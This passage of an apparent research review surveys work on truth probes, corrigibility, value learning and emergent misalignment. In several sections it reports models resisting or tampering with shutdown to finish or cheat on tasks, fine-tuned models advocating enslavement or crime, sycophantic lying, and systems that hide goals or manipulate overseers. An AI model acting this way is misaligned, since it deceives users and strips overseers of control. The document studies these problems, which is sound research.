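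Part of the difficulty may come from how researchers train the probes. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested eight models using probes trained only on TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions. The probes' average scores on three other sets of questions ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. Adding a second source of training data greatly improved scores in all five models trained to follow instructions. In one, Mistral-7B, scores on two of the sets rose by 42 and 33 percentage points. The much older and smaller GPT-2 models gained at most about 5 points, so whether there is a general signal to find may depend on the kind of model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on a broad multiple-choice exam than probes trained on the exam itself.

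Probes can also learn to recognise features that merely go along with correct answers, such as length. To prevent this, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether the word fitted. Correct and incorrect answers appeared equally often with each word, so the answer's length or style was no help. The researchers trained their probes on one quiz and tested them on two other sets of questions. Across three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, the probes scored 0.68 to 0.74 on one set and 0.57 to 0.68 on the other. They beat ordinary probes in five of six comparisons, although ordinary probes did better on the original quiz in two of the three models. This fits the idea that ordinary probes rely on shortcuts that work only on familiar questions.

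Even 0.74 is too low for a safety check. If the scores of true and false answers follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that accepts 90 per cent of true answers will also accept about 64 per cent of false ones. A system that searched for answers the probe accepted could therefore find many false ones.

There is less evidence about moving these probes between models. The probe that Usama and Chang moved from one language model to another was only slightly better than always guessing the more common outcome. Bhandari and colleagues cite Obeso and colleagues (2025), who had more success moving probes between larger models to check names and other entities in long answers.

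In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can have both general and specialised directions for truth. They studied statements that were true by definition, by observation, by logic, in fiction or in ethics. In a model with 70 billion parameters, a probe trained on any one of these kinds worked well on the others, but they also found directions that worked for only one kind. To predict how well a probe would transfer, they measured the angle between probes in a way that ignored directions in which the model's activity hardly varies. This measure explained 98 per cent of the variation in transfer, compared with 56 per cent for ordinary cosine similarity. Azizian and colleagues had used the ordinary measure, so their angles may understate what their probes had in common.

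A general direction may exist without contributing much to a model's answers. Ying and colleagues found that pushing a smaller model along its specialised directions raised the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by about 5 per cent on average, while pushing it along the general direction lowered them by about 7 per cent. They suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specialised ones that a probe can detect but the model doesn't use. If so, it could be useful for monitoring a system but a poor target for the system's goals.

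### Truth without honesty

An honest statement can be false if the speaker is mistaken, and a lie can be true by accident, so a probe that detects truth does not necessarily detect honesty. Ying and colleagues tested this by asking a model a science or mathematics question, then asking it again as a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. They counted the model as lying if it changed its answer to suit the user. Probes trained on other kinds of truth did little better than chance at detecting these lies.

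The failure results partly from the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In the raw versions of two models, probes trained on other truths detected these lies with a score of 0.74, but in the assistant versions the scores fell to 0.62 and 0.59. However, some of the supposed lies may have been honest answers. If someone says she has a doctorate in mathematics and believes the answer is A, that is evidence for A, so a model that changes its answer may have revised its estimate of which answer is correct.

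In another test, Ying and colleagues prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. They counted true statements as lies, because the user expected false ones. A probe that followed literal truth would have scored close to 0, and one that followed the user's expectations close to 1. The probes scored about 0.55, so they followed neither reliably. A probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together did well on each kind, but it needed examples of each, and developers won't have examples of a new kind of lie.

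Commenters on *A Test Suite for Concepts* raised a more basic doubt about honesty, with one worrying that a superintelligence might see people the way we see ants. In that commenter's example, someone who sets an ant trap tricks ants into carrying poison home as food. We wouldn't normally call that person dishonest, because honesty concerns communication and we don't think of ants as agents we communicate with. If honesty makes sense only between agents of similar ability who trade with each other, training a system to be honest may offer no protection once it is far more capable than we are.

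One reply compared the trap to a wartime ambush, which is deceptive but different from ordinary dishonesty. Another pointed out that waving a white flag and then attacking is dishonest, because surrender is a signal that both sides want to keep available. Enemies at war aren't trading partners, so dishonesty doesn't seem to require trade. It doesn't seem to require equality either, since an adult can lie to a small child. The child and the enemy soldier each have a way of communicating with the deceiver that both sides understand, and the ant doesn't.

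An AI system that answers questions in English also communicates in this sense, however capable it becomes, so its false answers can be lies. Tricks such as putting a false picture in front of the vault's camera may not count, because they are more like setting an ant trap than telling a lie. If nobody asked about the diamond, a system could play this trick without making a false statement. Developers would have to ask the right questions or include such tricks in the definition of honesty.

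Another commenter noted that "dishonest" usually expresses disapproval, which is one reason a justified ambush is at most an edge case of dishonesty. Developers could avoid this problem by requiring a system's statements to match its beliefs. Any agent that learns from what others tell it needs to know when to rely on them, so there is some reason to expect different agents to converge on this concept. Applying the definition still requires a way to identify the system's beliefs, which is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

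### Corrigibility and reflective concepts

*Corrigibility* is the disposition to accept correction, including shutdown. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), traces the idea to MIRI's 2014 proposal. The aim was to build systems that reliably want to cooperate with their programmers, even as they become more capable and while their goals are still imperfect. Building such systems is difficult because a system with almost any goal has a reason to prevent people from changing that goal. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Jeremy Gillen describes the original idea as a system that understands it may be flawed and never loses that understanding as it learns.

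Yudkowsky doubts that a very different mind would have the concept of corrigibility. In his 2024 reply to Wentworth, he predicted that such a mind's concepts would match human ones best for things like electrons, less well for possible actions, and worst for *reflective* concepts such as corrigibility and human values, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them.

Yudkowsky's example of a reflective concept is "easy to understand". Ease isn't a property of the environment, and an AI system may have nothing like effort. It might instead sort problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them, or only by whether it can predict them at all. Yudkowsky allowed that this concept might be general enough to have a counterpart in an AI system. He thinks most people fail to notice when a concept is reflective, because they mistake the boundaries of their own concepts for features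 of the world.

Other readers debated which concepts are reflective. One listed "appealing" as reflective and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as not. Another objected to "marriage" because people can disagree about whether a couple is married. A priest, for example, may hold that an annulled marriage never existed. Human values look reflective because many of them concern people's own emotions and control over their own futures, whereas a robot whose only goal is to reduce the amount of blue in the universe hardly needs to refer to itself.

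Some commenters questioned whether this matters. One argued that anyone can restate a reflective concept as facts about the speaker. For example, "easy to understand" could become "what most adults can follow after ten minutes' explanation", which a system could predict without any sense of effort. This commenter thought people could learn what an alien species finds easy, or considers ethical, without sharing its way of thinking. Another pointed out that predicting anything people influence requires a model of their internals, so an efficient predictor would probably represent human values explicitly. This second commenter didn't expect the system to adopt those values, but thought researchers might be able to extract them.

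These are good answers to the claim that a system would lack the concept, but they are weaker as a defence of using it in a goal. If we restate corrigibility as "doing what the programmers would accept as letting them correct it", the concept depends on the programmers' judgement, which a capable system can influence. The system could persuade them to accept less and less control, and each step would satisfy the restated goal, whereas nobody can change what an electron is by persuasion. So using human minds rather than the system's to set the concept's boundary helps with translation but leaves a problem of robustness.

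### Correction as a by-product of getting things done

In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell argue that corrigibility may come from the structure of tasks rather than from any particular kind of mind, which would make it a more natural concept. A *terminal* goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental* goal is something it wants because it helps with another goal. They imagine someone whose only terminal goal is to bake a chocolate cake, but who has no cocoa powder. This person wouldn't mind if the oven melted after the cake was done, but breaking the eggs while rushing out to buy cocoa would defeat the purpose of the trip. An instrumental goal comes with unstated limits, because pursuing it must not spoil the other steps.

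These limits go further in a restaurant whose chefs all want it to succeed. A chef baking a cake there doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order, so she avoids wasting ingredients that other dishes might need. She puts the eggs back where her colleagues will look for them, or tells her colleagues where they are. She helps keep plates clean and counters clear, since nearly every dish requires them. Her behaviour is predictable and open and has few side effects, all of which people want in a corrigible system. Wentworth and Lorell suggest building an agent that has only instrumental goals like these and no terminal goal. It would avoid interfering with anything that most plans need, whoever's plans they were.

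Any agent that divides a large task into smaller ones has a use for such limits, so very different minds might arrive at them. Yudkowsky predicts the opposite. The idea is still a research proposal, since Wentworth and Lorell have not yet defined the limits mathematically or shown that the same ones arise for many goals.

Harms, a researcher at MIRI, objected that the chefs cooperate because they want the same thing, which may not be true of an AI system and the people around it. He predicted that an agent with only instrumental goals would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, and asked why such an agent would let him spend its money. The reply was that the agent would build such things only in ways that didn't interfere with other plans, and would make them available for those plans. Harms found this helpful and agreed that there might be some hope if the same limits appear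 in most planning, but he thought an agent might often need to check unusual cases individually.

Limits that suit most plans may leave out what particular people want. They would probably protect clean air and electricity, which almost every plan needs, better than a meadow that one family wants to leave unmown. It is also unclear whether they would make an agent accept shutdown. A chef stops when the owner tells her to because the owner may know something about the restaurant that she doesn't. If she is sure the owner is wrong, she no longer expects obeying to help the restaurant, and nothing about instrumental goals requires her to stop.

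### Correction as the only goal

In *0. CAST* (2024), short for "corrigibility as singular target", Harms gives his own reasons to think corrigibility is a fairly simple concept. He describes it as the single property behind obedience, caution, transparency, low impact and willingness to accept changes. He thinks people can learn to recognise it fairly easily, and that AI systems should be able to imitate it in familiar settings. He wants developers to make it a system's only goal because any additional goal, even a benevolent one, would give the system a reason to resist correction. A purely corrigible system can still do useful work because people ask it to.

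Harms also hoped that developers wouldn't have to get the concept exactly right. A system with most goals will protect those goals, even if they are flawed. But a system that is almost corrigible should help its developers find and fix its remaining flaws, which would bring it closer to full corrigibility. He borrowed Christiano's image of a *basin of attraction*, in which a ball released anywhere nearby rolls to the bottom. If he is right, corrigibility could be a good target even if different learners form slightly different versions of it.

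His attempt to define the concept mathematically failed catastrophically, in his own words. He wanted to measure how much power people have over what happens. In a simplified version, f(x, y) is the outcome the system brings about for a person whose values are x and whose actions express the values y. If v and v′ are two sets of values drawn at random, the person's power is

E[v(f(v′, v))] − E[v(f(v′, v′))]

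where E is the average over the draws and v(…) is how good an outcome is by the values v. A system should score well by doing whatever people's actions ask for. But in the second term, the actions express the person's real values, and the formula subtracts the result. The system can therefore raise its score by making the outcome terrible whenever people's actions match their values. In the first term, the two rarely match, so it can be obedient there and lose nothing. Real people's actions usually do match their values, so in practice the system would ruin everything.

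A concept can exist even if the formula for it is bad, since nobody has a good formula for "dog" either. But a bad formula shows how badly a goal can go wrong when it only seems to capture a concept. Harms regards manipulation as the hard part of corrigibility. Developers want a system to inform them without manipulating them, but any useful information may change their minds. Under the proposal, a corrigible system would also be open to misuse, because the system would serve whoever controls it.

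Gillen objects to the basin argument. He compares the task to building a new kind of cargo ship that must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, when the builders can test it only on a lake. They can fix every leak they see, but to prepare for the storm they need a theory of how it will differ from the lake. For an AI system, the storm corresponds to the time after it has done years of research, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its goals. Earlier tests, however many, can miss flaws that appear only then. Training a system on examples of its bad behaviour may also stop the behaviour without removing its cause.

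A nearly corrigible system would help, but it too would have to guess how it would change. Gillen works through various ways an advanced mind might be built and concludes that this route is almost certain to fail. His conclusion is about designs that don't exist yet, but his point that tests can't reveal every flaw holds more generally. Harms has since accepted much of the criticism. He notes that a mind can behave almost corrigibly and still need an almost completely different design to become fully corrigible.

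### What the tests have covered

When Harms discussed his proposal in a podcast interview recorded in October 2025, essentially no one had tested it, and there were no training runs or benchmarks to report. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) contains the nearest test from that time. It describes a way to rewrite a goal so that a system pursuing it accepts updates. In the first of two simple simulated grid worlds, agents with the rewritten goal usually behaved as intended, while agents in the other set-ups almost never did. In the second, agents with the rewritten goal came closest to the intended behaviour, but agents given large rewards for accepting updates did about as well.

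In a further experiment, three language models had to write code that passed a series of tests, and could try to avoid shutdown in order to cheat. They stopped trying to avoid shutdown when the prompt gave the rewritten version as their goal. This suggests that the models understood the goal well enough to follow it. But a prompt is an instruction for one task, so the result doesn't show whether training could make a model corrigible in unfamiliar situations.

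Others doubt that the problem is as serious as MIRI believes. A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* argued that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was already the kind of agent that should, according to the theory, resist correction, and asked whether anyone expected it to hack its developer to avoid retirement. The commenter thought experiments in which models do resist have other explanations. The cooperation of current models counts as evidence, but Schlatter and colleagues (2026) found that some models tamper with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

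*ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a way to test for such behaviour more widely. It inserts a shutdown request at a chosen point in records of AI systems at work, taken from existing benchmarks and real sessions with software developers. Researchers can then see how a model responds in many kinds of task without inventing a new scenario for each. Fixed scenarios can also leak into a model's training data, and this method avoids that by using new tasks as they appear. To find out whether trained corrigibility generalises, researchers could train a model to accept correction in some kinds of work and use this method to test it in others. They would still be testing the model while people were able to shut it down.

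## Human values as learned by predicting people

If developers could make a system honest and willing to accept correction, they wouldn't have to specify everything that people care about. But a system that learns to predict people may learn much of this anyway. It can hardly predict whether someone will leave a job or give money to a stranger without some idea of what that person wants. If human values form a single natural concept, and learning to predict people is enough to acquire it, developers would only need to make that concept the system's goal.

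### Alignment by default

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth asked whether ordinary training might give a system the right goal even if nobody had a theory of how to do so. He imagined a network that first learns to predict large amounts of data and is then trained further on data about what people want.

Accurate prediction doesn't by itself provide a usable concept. A simulation of every molecule in a person's body would contain their values only in the sense that the body does, and nobody could pick them out. The same goes for trees in a molecular simulation of a forest. But real networks can't track molecules, so they rely on summaries. Researchers have found networks in which a single neuron or a simple direction responds to trees.

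Wentworth expected something similar for values. "Tree" is a natural concept even though trees are a jumble that evolution produced, so the same could be true of human values, which may be a jumble of drives that happened to help our ancestors reproduce. He suggested that values are a property of humans in roughly the way that a branching pattern is a property of trees, so a learner that knew about humans would know about values too. He gave a 70 per cent chance that many kinds of system trained to predict would end up with a simple representation of human values. He later explained that this estimate was about the things people care about, and raised it to at least 85 per cent. He was less certain that values themselves are a natural abstraction. The difference matters for an AI system's goal because friendship and physical safety could both be natural concepts even if how much of one people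 will give up for the other is not.

Data on what people want comes from some process, such as asking people to rate answers, that captures their values imperfectly. A system that fits the data perfectly will learn to please the raters. Wentworth hoped the data would be too noisy for the system to model the rating process. Its existing concept of human values would then be the easiest way to predict the ratings, and training would attach its goal to that concept. But the data must also be good enough to lead the system to human values, and he acknowledged that data meeting both conditions may not exist.

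A dataset that started in this range could leave it as it grew. The raters' predictable mistakes would add up in favour of the concept "what the raters will say", as they did for the reporter that answered questions about the vault. More data would then attach the goal to the wrong concept, even though it usually improves a system. Random slips don't matter, because no concept predicts them.

One commenter pointed out that a good predictor would also have many concepts for what various groups of people say about values. These concepts would fit the ratings better than human values do, because ratings depend on what people say. Wentworth basically agreed, and wrote that this was why he expected alignment by default to fail even if the natural abstraction hypothesis held.

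If the network did have a simple representation of human values, he gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that further training would attach its goal to them. Multiplied by his 70 per cent, that gives 7 to 14 per cent, which fits his overall estimate of about 10 per cent. He expected failure to come mainly from trial and error. Developers would try different objectives and keep the systems that seemed to behave well, which favours systems that are good at appearing to behave well. Ben Pace, another commenter, was more worried about systems that develop their own goals during training and hide them until they are powerful enough to act.

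Wentworth thought the chance of long-run success might be half as large. The developers would have to rely on the first aligned system to help align its successors, with no sure way to tell that it was aligned. A system that only looked aligned would design a successor even better at deceiving people. Wentworth still considered success by this route close to the best case, because the system would be pursuing an essentially correct model of human values.

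Researchers might themselves try to find the representation of human values inside the network. Wentworth noted that they don't know what type of thing they would be looking for, so they might not recognise it.

### Inferring one value from another

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) proposes a structure for what such a system would have to represent. He begins with the problem that people have countless values their behavior has never revealed. For example, he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had occasion to run away from one. The more a system can do, the more of these values it needs to know. Statistics about other people's choices work well for recommending music but can't help with outcomes that have never occurred.

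His answer is that most values depend on other values, so a system can infer the ones it hasn't observed. He writes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σᵢ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. Impact(o, xᵢ) is the difference the person believes o makes to the expected value of another outcome xᵢ. For example, suppose Miriam values having flu at −100 and not having it at 0. She believes a vaccination would lower her risk from 10 per cent to 4 per cent, and she doesn't care about being vaccinated for its own sake. The vaccination's value to her is then (−100 × 0.04) − (−100 × 0.10) = 6.

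Inverse reinforcement learning, a common method, infers what a person finds rewarding from what they do. De Font-Reaulx warns that if Miriam gets vaccinated to avoid flu, the method might infer that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself. A system that made this mistake could go on vaccinating her after flu had died out. A system that had inferred her reason would stop, and would also predict that she would welcome any other protection against flu.

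This structure makes "what Miriam wants" more likely to be a natural concept. A learner that knows her basic values and her beliefs can work out thousands of her other values instead of storing each one. *Value Learning Needs a Low Dimensional Bottleneck* offers a reason to expect this kind of compactness in evolved creatures: their limited brains force their goals through a narrow channel. It also warns that AI systems might not have such a channel, so their values could be harder to infer than ours.

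De Font-Reaulx concludes that a system could easily learn how people feel about unprecedented catastrophes. This seems right, since a catastrophe would ruin nearly everything anyone cares about, and small errors about people's basic values wouldn't change the answer. In other unfamiliar cases, the answer depends on exactly what those basic values are. For example, whether Miriam would want a computer copy of her mind to outlive her depends on whether she values her body, her experiences or the completion of her projects, which a system couldn't infer from her vaccinations.

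He also leaves open what to do about values that rest on false beliefs. His example is a man who smokes only because he wrongly thinks it is harmless. A system could calculate what the man wants using his own beliefs or accurate ones. Both calculations give a definite answer, and a good model of the man would contain everything needed for either.

### Too many natural abstractions

Charlie Steiner generalised this difficulty into an objection to the whole plan. People describe one another in many ways, for different purposes, and "human values" refers to several of the resulting abstractions. If none of them is natural, developers can no longer be confident that the system's concept matches theirs. But he thinks that if one is natural, nearly all of them probably are, and there may even be a continuous range of them.

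Suppose a woman reads posts on her phone until two every morning. She says she values sleep and is ashamed of the habit. If she thought carefully, she might decide that the friends she talks to at night are worth some tiredness, but that most of the reading isn't. Her behaviour, her stated ideals and her considered judgement are each a reasonable summary of what she wants. By any of the three, she would want to get out if her house caught fire. But a powerful system that followed her behaviour might design an app she could never put down, while one that followed her stated ideals might lock her phone at ten.

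Steiner concluded that the structure of the world would provide most, but not almost all, of what is needed to pick out a goal. Developers would still have to choose their examples carefully and set high standards for telling good results from bad ones. He also pointed out that once a network has found one way of solving a problem, it gains little from finding another, so its random starting values may determine which of several natural concepts it learns.

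*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions*, a short and admittedly unconfident reply, argues that some abstractions are more natural than others. A concept is more natural if more learning algorithms favour it and if efficient models of the world represent it more simply. AI systems would tend to use the most natural version of a concept, so the others would matter less. The reply defines *ideal values* as those that fully informed people would be happy for a powerful system to pursue. It tentatively suggests that the most natural version of human values is close to these, namely "the minimal latents of ideal values", presumably the smallest set of underlying variables that explains them. A commenter objected that this concedes the point, because the system would learn something other than the values we want it to pursue.

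The reply is right that naturalness comes in degrees, but this helps only if the most natural concept is the one we want, and it probably isn't. For a system that predicts what people do, the most useful concept is a summary of their behaviour. A language model predicts what people write, so the ideals people profess may be easier for it to learn. Considered judgement is harder to learn in both cases, because people rarely think for long with all the facts in front of them. It also fails the redundancy condition for a natural latent, since no ordinary sample of what someone says and does reveals what they would conclude if they did think that way.

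A system may still be able to compute considered judgement. If we replace the smoker's beliefs with accurate ones in de Font-Reaulx's formula, the result is what he would want if he knew the risks. In such cases, considered judgement is a function of basic values and facts, both of which may be more natural than the judgement itself. But people who reflect can also change their basic values, and the formula has no term for such changes. For example, someone who thinks long enough about taking revenge may stop wanting it.

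Combining the values of many people causes a further problem, because they share some tendencies that many of them would not want a powerful system to serve. Anyone who observes a few people can learn what nearly everyone shares, such as a dislike of pain and a wish to protect their children. These shared values are the best candidate for a natural concept of human values as a whole, but people also share a tendency to favour their own group and to want their enemies to suffer.

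All of this is informal, because nobody has worked through a comparable case in the mathematics of natural latents, a gap that *A Test Suite for Concepts* points out. One of its readers doubted that even "chair" is natural, since stools, rocking chairs and aeroplane seats may have little in common except that one person can sit on them. "Human values" could similarly cover whatever plays a certain part in people's choices.

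### Narrow training, broad misconduct

Language models have learned to predict vast amounts of human writing, so they provide a partial test of what prediction teaches. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* (further trained) OpenAI's model GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. Afterwards the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and even advocated enslaving humans. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

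Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got similar results by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. A model trained on bad car advice answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice had no such effect. They then trained a different model by rewarding it for wrong answers. It also became broadly misaligned, even though a reward is only a number and conveys much less information than a written answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training may draw on a representation the model already had.

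They looked for it by using a sparse autoencoder to break GPT-4o's activity into 2.1 million features and comparing those features before and after fine-tuning. They found ten that strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The most powerful, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The change in its activity also distinguished every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

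If a model had separate concepts of insecure code, dangerous medical advice and bank robbery, training it on one should have little effect on the others. The results therefore suggest that the model has a broader concept of bad conduct, and that a little training can change how its own behaviour relates to that concept. Further training on a few hundred correct answers, even on an unrelated subject, removed nearly all of the misalignment.

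*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a language model to an author who can write many characters, or *personas*. The model learns these from the people and fictional characters in its training text. Later training selects and refines the one that answers users, and each training example is evidence about what that character is like.

A made-up example shows how narrow evidence can have broad effects. Suppose the model initially assigns a 99 per cent probability to the character being competent and helpful, and 1 per cent to it being malicious. A helpful programmer leaves a serious security hole in 1 per cent of answers, and a malicious programmer does so in half. After one insecure answer, the probability that the character is malicious rises to 34 per cent, and after a second, to 96 per cent. Real training changes a model much more gradually. But once the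 character is probably malicious, the model will predict malicious answers to other questions too.

An experiment with altered prompts supports this explanation. If the user explicitly asks for insecure code, for example to teach a class, training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned. So the model distinguishes a programmer who sabotages a user from one who does what the user asked, even when the code is the same.

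However, the same mechanism operates where morality isn't involved. A model that learned to use old-fashioned names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, giving the number of US states as 38. Models have learned which traits tend to go together in writers and the characters they write about. A real programmer who leaves security holes is usually careless or in a hurry, but a fictional one who does it on purpose may well be a villain who wants to rule the world. The models' broad concept of bad conduct may come more from such stories than from how misconduct clusters in real people.

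### What separate training runs share

Several studies looked for a shared concept by comparing models that became misaligned in separate training runs. Soligo and colleagues (2025) found that directions associated with misalignment were very similar across such models, with a cosine similarity mostly above 0.8. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared parts of the network. They fine-tuned three copies of a model with 3 billion parameters on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice. In each copy, they ranked 368 *attention heads*, which move information between words, by how much they contributed to the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. If the rankings were random, the chance of even one head appearing in all three lists would be less than one in a thousand.

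They then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the same heads in the original model. The table gives the share of answers that were coherent but misaligned.

| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

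They also put the output of the three shared heads from one copy into another, which restored between 59 and 119 per cent of the heads' usual effect on which of two fixed answers the model preferred. Each percentage in the table comes from only nine questions, though the effect is large for the financial and sports copies.

These three copies started from the same model, so their agreement suggests that the concept was there before fine-tuning, but doesn't show that different learners arrive at it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that they do, from four models in three families. In all four, misalignment training strengthened features for manipulation, sarcasm and requests to abandon the model's rules, and weakened features for refusal and being an assistant. Steering with a single feature could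 make one model misaligned in 62 per cent of its answers, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning.

Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that activated the features responsible, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and the harmful use of power. The documents were a stand-in for the models' training data, which the developers haven't disclosed. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on computer-written questions and answers with the same content did. One explanation that fits the persona account is that bad answers to users are evidence about the assistant in a way that stories about villains aren't. Vetter and colleagues themselves attribute the difference to the question-and-answer structure or to the style of computer-written text.

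*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) disputes that there is a single general misalignment direction. In one model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medically trained model's own misalignment direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, while removing the insecure-code model's direction raised them to 15.3 per cent. Converting the training examples from advice to code, or from code to advice, while keeping their content the same roughly halved the effect of training on average.

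Li and colleagues also found that a fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more harmful when the question was closer to the training data, as measured in the original model's activity. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73. Models they simply told to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that activity before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned a model's answers would be afterwards. These results are good evidence against a wholesale switch to an evil character, but weaker evidence against *The Persona Selection Model*, which allows the character to vary with the context.

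Another of their results makes it less clear that the shared direction concerns morality. They trained a model to express unpopular but harmless tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Its direction had a similarity of 0.80 with the one from harmful medical advice. The direction may therefore be closer to "an answer most people would dislike" than to "a harmful answer". A system that aimed to avoid answers most people would dislike would have a reason to suppress odd tastes and unpopular truths.

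### One moral concept or several

Emergent misalignment shows how models represent bad conduct, but an AI system with the goal of serving human values would also have to balance different goods against each other. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, compared 14 models from four families using Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They found a direction for each concern in every model before any training to act as an assistant. The directions came from short scenarios, and each also helped to pick out Reddit posts that people had labelled with the same concern, though some did so only slightly better than chance.

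This supports convergence, at least among models that learned from similar text. But training the models as assistants changed the directions differently in each. Care stood out more in one Llama model and sanctity in Mistral, while all five moral concerns became harder to distinguish in one Qwen model. If developers attached a goal to these directions and then continued training, the balance between moral concerns could shift, even if the system still had a concept for each.

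Yu and colleagues interpret their results as support for the view that morality has several irreducible parts. But they chose the five parts in advance, so their method could hardly have found a different division. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) measured how much the directions for six moral foundations overlap in two smaller models. The average similarity between two directions was between 0.22 and 0.27, so by a rough calculation, one common direction would account for a little over a third of each. That common direction could represent a general sense of right and wrong, or just the fact that a text is about morality.

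The same study examined dilemmas in which two foundations conflict, such as loyalty to a friend and fairness to a stranger. The directions for the two foundations accounted for only about 12 per cent of how the models represented a dilemma. So even a perfect list of the models' moral concepts might leave out much of what the models have learned about how people choose when those concepts conflict. That knowledge is essential to a goal, because almost any large plan sacrifices one good for another.

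### Good characters and superintelligence

Current methods for making language models behave well rely on good characters in the training text. *Taking the Training Wheels Off* argues that this works for tasks on a human scale, where one can ask what Atticus Finch, the principled lawyer in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, would do. It predicts that the method will fail once models are far more capable than any person, because they will have no examples at that level to imitate.

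*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (Bostock, March 2026) sets out the argument in more detail. Bostock accepts that the persona account is roughly right for now. If Claude, Anthropic's model, were controlling a robot on its way to the coffee machine, its character would keep it from kicking aside a baby in its path. But Claude's training text contains no real superintelligence, so further training would force it to extrapolate its character to choices that no person has faced, using concepts that no person has. People who became far more intelligent by a process they endorsed would also have to extrapolate their values. Bostock expects Claude's extrapolated values to differ from theirs, because a model becomes more capable through rewards for solving programming and mathematics problems, which is nothing like how people grow.

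He also doubts that there is a simple natural abstraction of the good for both to converge on. In his experience, people who claim to have found one leave out much of what he values. He adds that the theorems about natural latents wouldn't apply, because a superintelligence would predict the world differently and better than we do. This is partly too strong, since the theorems require two minds to agree only about the chosen observables, and a superintelligence could agree with us about how people behave in familiar situations. But his argument concerns situations that people have never observed, where the theorems don't help.

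One commenter objected that people who enhanced their own intelligence would have no kind superintelligence to imitate either, so it is unfair to compare a specific way of training AI with an unspecified way of improving humans. Adding to a person's brain, for instance, might distort their values as much as training distorts a model's. Another argued that a model's motives would mostly carry over from one stage of training to the next, and that it wouldn't suddenly discover it was superintelligent and have to guess how to behave. They were more worried about a character that resents its work and hides its resentment until it no longer has to care what people think.

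That danger depends on what the character is like before the model becomes superintelligent, so developers have some chance of detecting it in time. Continuity also doesn't fully answer Bostock, because a character can gradually change into one its developers never intended. Anthropic is unsure how long the persona account will remain accurate. Models acquire their characters from predicting text, but the later stages of training grew substantially in 2025. Making those stages longer and more intensive might make models resemble those characters less.

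A third commenter suggested using the method only to produce AI systems that do safety research at about human level, which would then work on aligning more capable systems. Wentworth had proposed the same route in 2020 for turning one aligned system into lasting alignment. At that level, the training text still contains plenty of good people to imitate. But the AI researchers would be designing systems unlike anyone in that text, and people would have to judge the designs without knowing for certain that the AI researchers shared their values.

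## Kindness, fairness and moral goodness

Language models learn about kindness from people who write about it, so their having the concept is no evidence that a mind with a different history would form it. People who hope such a mind would be kind often point to how humans became kind. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, yet most people came to care about others for their own sake. Ruthless people haven't taken over the population, apparently because others notice them and stop dealing with them. So perhaps most minds that grow up among other agents, and do better by getting along with them, come to care about those agents. If so, an AI system trained in such conditions would want our lives to go well, even if it didn't share our taste in music.

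Nate Soares (2022), in *Niceness is unnatural*, sets out this hope in order to reject it.

### What made people kind

Soares argues that kindness helped our ancestors, presumably by making alliances easier to form, and that other traits could have done the same. An agent could build a record of honesty, make its thinking easy for others to read, or merge with its allies into a single agent, all without caring what happens to anyone else.

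Minds that do come to care about others could still differ greatly in how they care. Soares lists some of the settings that evolution had to fix in us, such as how much of another's aims to adopt, how long to stay patient and which kinds of cheating to resent. With other settings, we might not call the result kindness. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* reports Paul Christiano's argument that AI systems may well be at least somewhat nice, as people are to animals. That comparison shows how much the settings matter, since many people love their dogs but have them neutered and feed them other animals. A superintelligence with that sort of affection for us might keep us alive, since this would take few of its resources, but not let us run our own lives.

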